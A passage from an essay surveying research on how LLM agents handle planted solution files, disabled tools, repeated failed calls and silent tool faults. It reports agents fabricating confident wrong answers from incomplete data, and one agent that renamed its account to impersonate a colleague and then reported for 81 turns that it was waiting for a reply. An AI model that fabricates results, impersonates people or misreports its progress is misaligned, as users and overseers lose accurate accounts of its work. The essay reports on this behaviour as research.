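- *Tools.* Adding a file editor to the command line reduced interaction on SWE-Bench in all four comparisons, by between an eighth and a half.
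- *Training.* Command A Reasoning interacted in 3.7% of AppWorld runs after fine-tuning on AppWorld alone, and in 6.3% after fine-tuning on a broader set of tasks. The narrow training raised success on a single attempt from about 35% to 44%, but the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks when each had ten attempts.

The paper concludes that settings that increase curiosity also give the best results on the ordinary benchmarks. That was true of the prompts, but the file editor improved task success while reducing interaction. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to use what they find, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back, but none increased interaction.

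### Does using the solution look like cheating?

An agent might leave the file unopened because opening an answer key looks like cheating. If so, the experiment would be measuring obedience, and a low score would not show that the agent fails to notice unexpected information.

Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that agents suspect a trap. They had a language model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each discovery and sort the runs without interaction into five categories. It classified no runs as showing suspicion of a trap, and at most 5% as stating a preference for solving the task independently. No category covered concern about cheating, so runs where the agent had that concern could have been classified as "preference". On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the sorted runs never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in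 50% and mentioned it without pursuing it in 45%, so in many of those runs the agent had at least noticed the solution.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is only weak evidence that the factor didn't influence its behavior. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that influenced them.

Comparing file names gives better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same rate as for solution.sh. An agent can't know that a README contains the answer before opening it, so a wish to avoid cheating can't explain why the agent didn't open it. I think this shows that agents often fail to investigate, though they may have left solution.sh alone for a different reason.

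The cheating explanation is hardest to rule out on AppWorld, where the help text describes exactly what the command does and extra reasoning made no difference. The high success rate when agents were told to run the file neither confirms nor rules out this explanation, because the instruction both drew attention to the file and gave permission to use it. A better test would be to tell agents that they may use anything they find, without mentioning a solution. Another would be to plant useful information that isn't an answer, such as a note that a tool has been replaced.

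### Tools that announce their failure

An agent can ignore a planted solution and still finish the task its own way, but if a tool breaks, it has to change its plan. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) contains 830 questions that agents answer by calling database functions, which they must find among 4,450. Each question has at least two separate solutions. When the agent tries one solution, the benchmark can disable the function it calls and return a message that the function is disabled and the agent should try a different one.

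Accuracy fell from 71% to 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38% for GPT-4o. Three open models lost between 39% and 45% of their accuracy. But much of the difficulty was in finding a backup function. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, and in another 12% to 26% it appeared but the agent never used it. When Qwen 2.5 had only three functions to choose from and didn't need to search, disabling a function reduced its accuracy only slightly.

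Agents also need to recognise when no backup exists. When all the available functions were useless, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

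Kraishan's experiment measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. It put one fault into each run of 24 multi-step tasks, using six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91% of runs. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a separate run without the fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time, so timeouts and renamed parameters, with recovery rates of about 59% to 60%, did little measurable harm. The recovery rate fell to 40% when a tool was missing.

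A program around the model can also handle some announced changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a repair layer for tools with renamed parameters, outdated examples or confusing alternatives. The layer raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58% to 80.5% on one benchmark and from 72% to 81% on another. Retrying alone didn't explain the gains.

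### Repeating the call that just failed

After a failed call, most agent programs add the call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The paper measures the corrective gain,

ln p(failed call | context before it) − ln p(failed call | context with the call and its error).

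A positive gain means the record makes repeating the failed call less likely. In simulated office tasks, the gain was negative for all six models, so the record made a repeat more likely. The gain averaged −17.4 nats, or about −1 nat per token (a short piece of text), which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. The model's most probable output became an exact repeat in 19% of cases, up from zero. This rate ranged from 0% for two models to 43% for the smallest.

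Gumaan explains this by language models' tendency to copy text already in their context. To test this, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call, and 83% of the effect remained. Restoring the real error message made a repeat slightly more likely in the office tasks and slightly less likely when the models repaired programs. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect. A model may therefore register the error and still repeat the call, because its tendency to copy has a stronger effect than the error message.

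Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks:

| What the program does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
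| Keeps the call but blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failure did worst because it restored the context that had produced the failed call. The model always chose its most probable output, so it repeated the call. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Blocking repeated calls stopped most loops but did not increase the number of tasks solved, since a model can avoid one wrong call and then make another.

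Repeating a failed call can also be sensible. Suppose a temporary fault has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry, and the agent at first considers temporary and permanent faults equally likely. Retrying once is reasonable, but after three failed retries a permanent fault is eight times as likely as a temporary one, and by the tenth retry it is no longer reasonable to continue.

Larger models seem to repeat themselves less. Kraishan found three or more identical calls in a row in under 2% of runs with a fault, but each fault occurred only once, so a retry would often have worked. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) included lasting faults. Its four agents, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, retried the same visibly failing call at least three times in 8% of runs with lasting faults.

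### Tools that fail silently

When a tool returns a plausible wrong answer, the agent gets no error message. In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated such answers as a problem in 59% of runs, compared with 91% for announced faults. They also reported a problem in 27% of runs where the tool had worked correctly, so they may have been right by chance in some of the 59%. Across all fault types, reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10 percentage points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often.

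Kaynar and colleagues found that incomplete data was especially likely to mislead agents. When a tool returned only part of its result, 38% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer, compared with 15% when the system denied permission. In 78% of the permission-denied runs, the agent admitted that it had no answer. In one run with incomplete data, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

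Retrying wouldn't have exposed this fault, because the tool would have shortened the data again. The agent needed an expectation to check the result against, such as the number of rows in the table, or another route to the same data. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks final answers against the tools' outputs and uses a stronger model to supervise the agent after visible errors. This raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut the share of fabricated answers from 17% to 11%. But the monitor's arithmetic check would accept the $32,000, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

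Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested stronger models on 400 tasks. Each fault either produces an error message or silently returns a wrong result, and it affects either the first call or every call. A silent fault on every call is the closest of these to an unannounced change in the environment's dynamics. The researchers also tried a prompt that warns of possible tool failures and describes ways to recover. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

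| Model | No fault | Error, first call | Error, every call | Silent, first call | Silent, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

The warning raised Gemini's success after a silent first-call fault from 7% to 43%, so the model could often handle wrong results that it would otherwise have accepted. But the prompt also explained how to recover, so some of the gain may come from better recovery rather than better detection. The researchers used the warning only in runs with faults, so they did not measure how often it would lead the agent to doubt correct results and waste calls on tools that work.

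A milder prompt may not be enough. When Kraishan asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected, the model noticed no more faults than before. Kraishan's silent faults may also have been harder to spot than those of Zhu and colleagues. Many of Kraishan's only changed a number by 20% to 60%, while Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example of theirs.

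### Which failures shrink in stronger models?

Among small models, the tendency to copy failed calls weakens as size increases. In the SmolLM2 family, the copying part of Gumaan's effect fell from 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while the effect of the error message hardly changed. A line fitted through all six models predicts that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time shifts this estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast.

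Stronger models also seem able to handle temporary faults that come with an error message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well after such a fault as without one. Lasting faults remain much harder even with an error message, because the agent has to find another way to do the task or recognise that none exists.

Silent faults, such as incomplete data, remain the clearest problem. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of all runs with faults but in 27% of those with incomplete data. An agent's general success rate is also a poor guide to how it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 overall but fabricated answers in 19% of runs, about as often as the much weaker Llama-3.1-70B.

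Zhu and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 18 percentage points to the success rate when there are no faults, but only 5 to the rate of recovery from faults. The estimate comes from six open models of different families and designs, so differences in training could explain part of the result. Wang, Hager and colleagues also found that larger models answered more questions correctly but were no more resilient when functions failed.

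None of these experiments used the best models now available. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in Zhu and colleagues' study. Engländer and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so whether a stronger model would open the planted file remains unknown.
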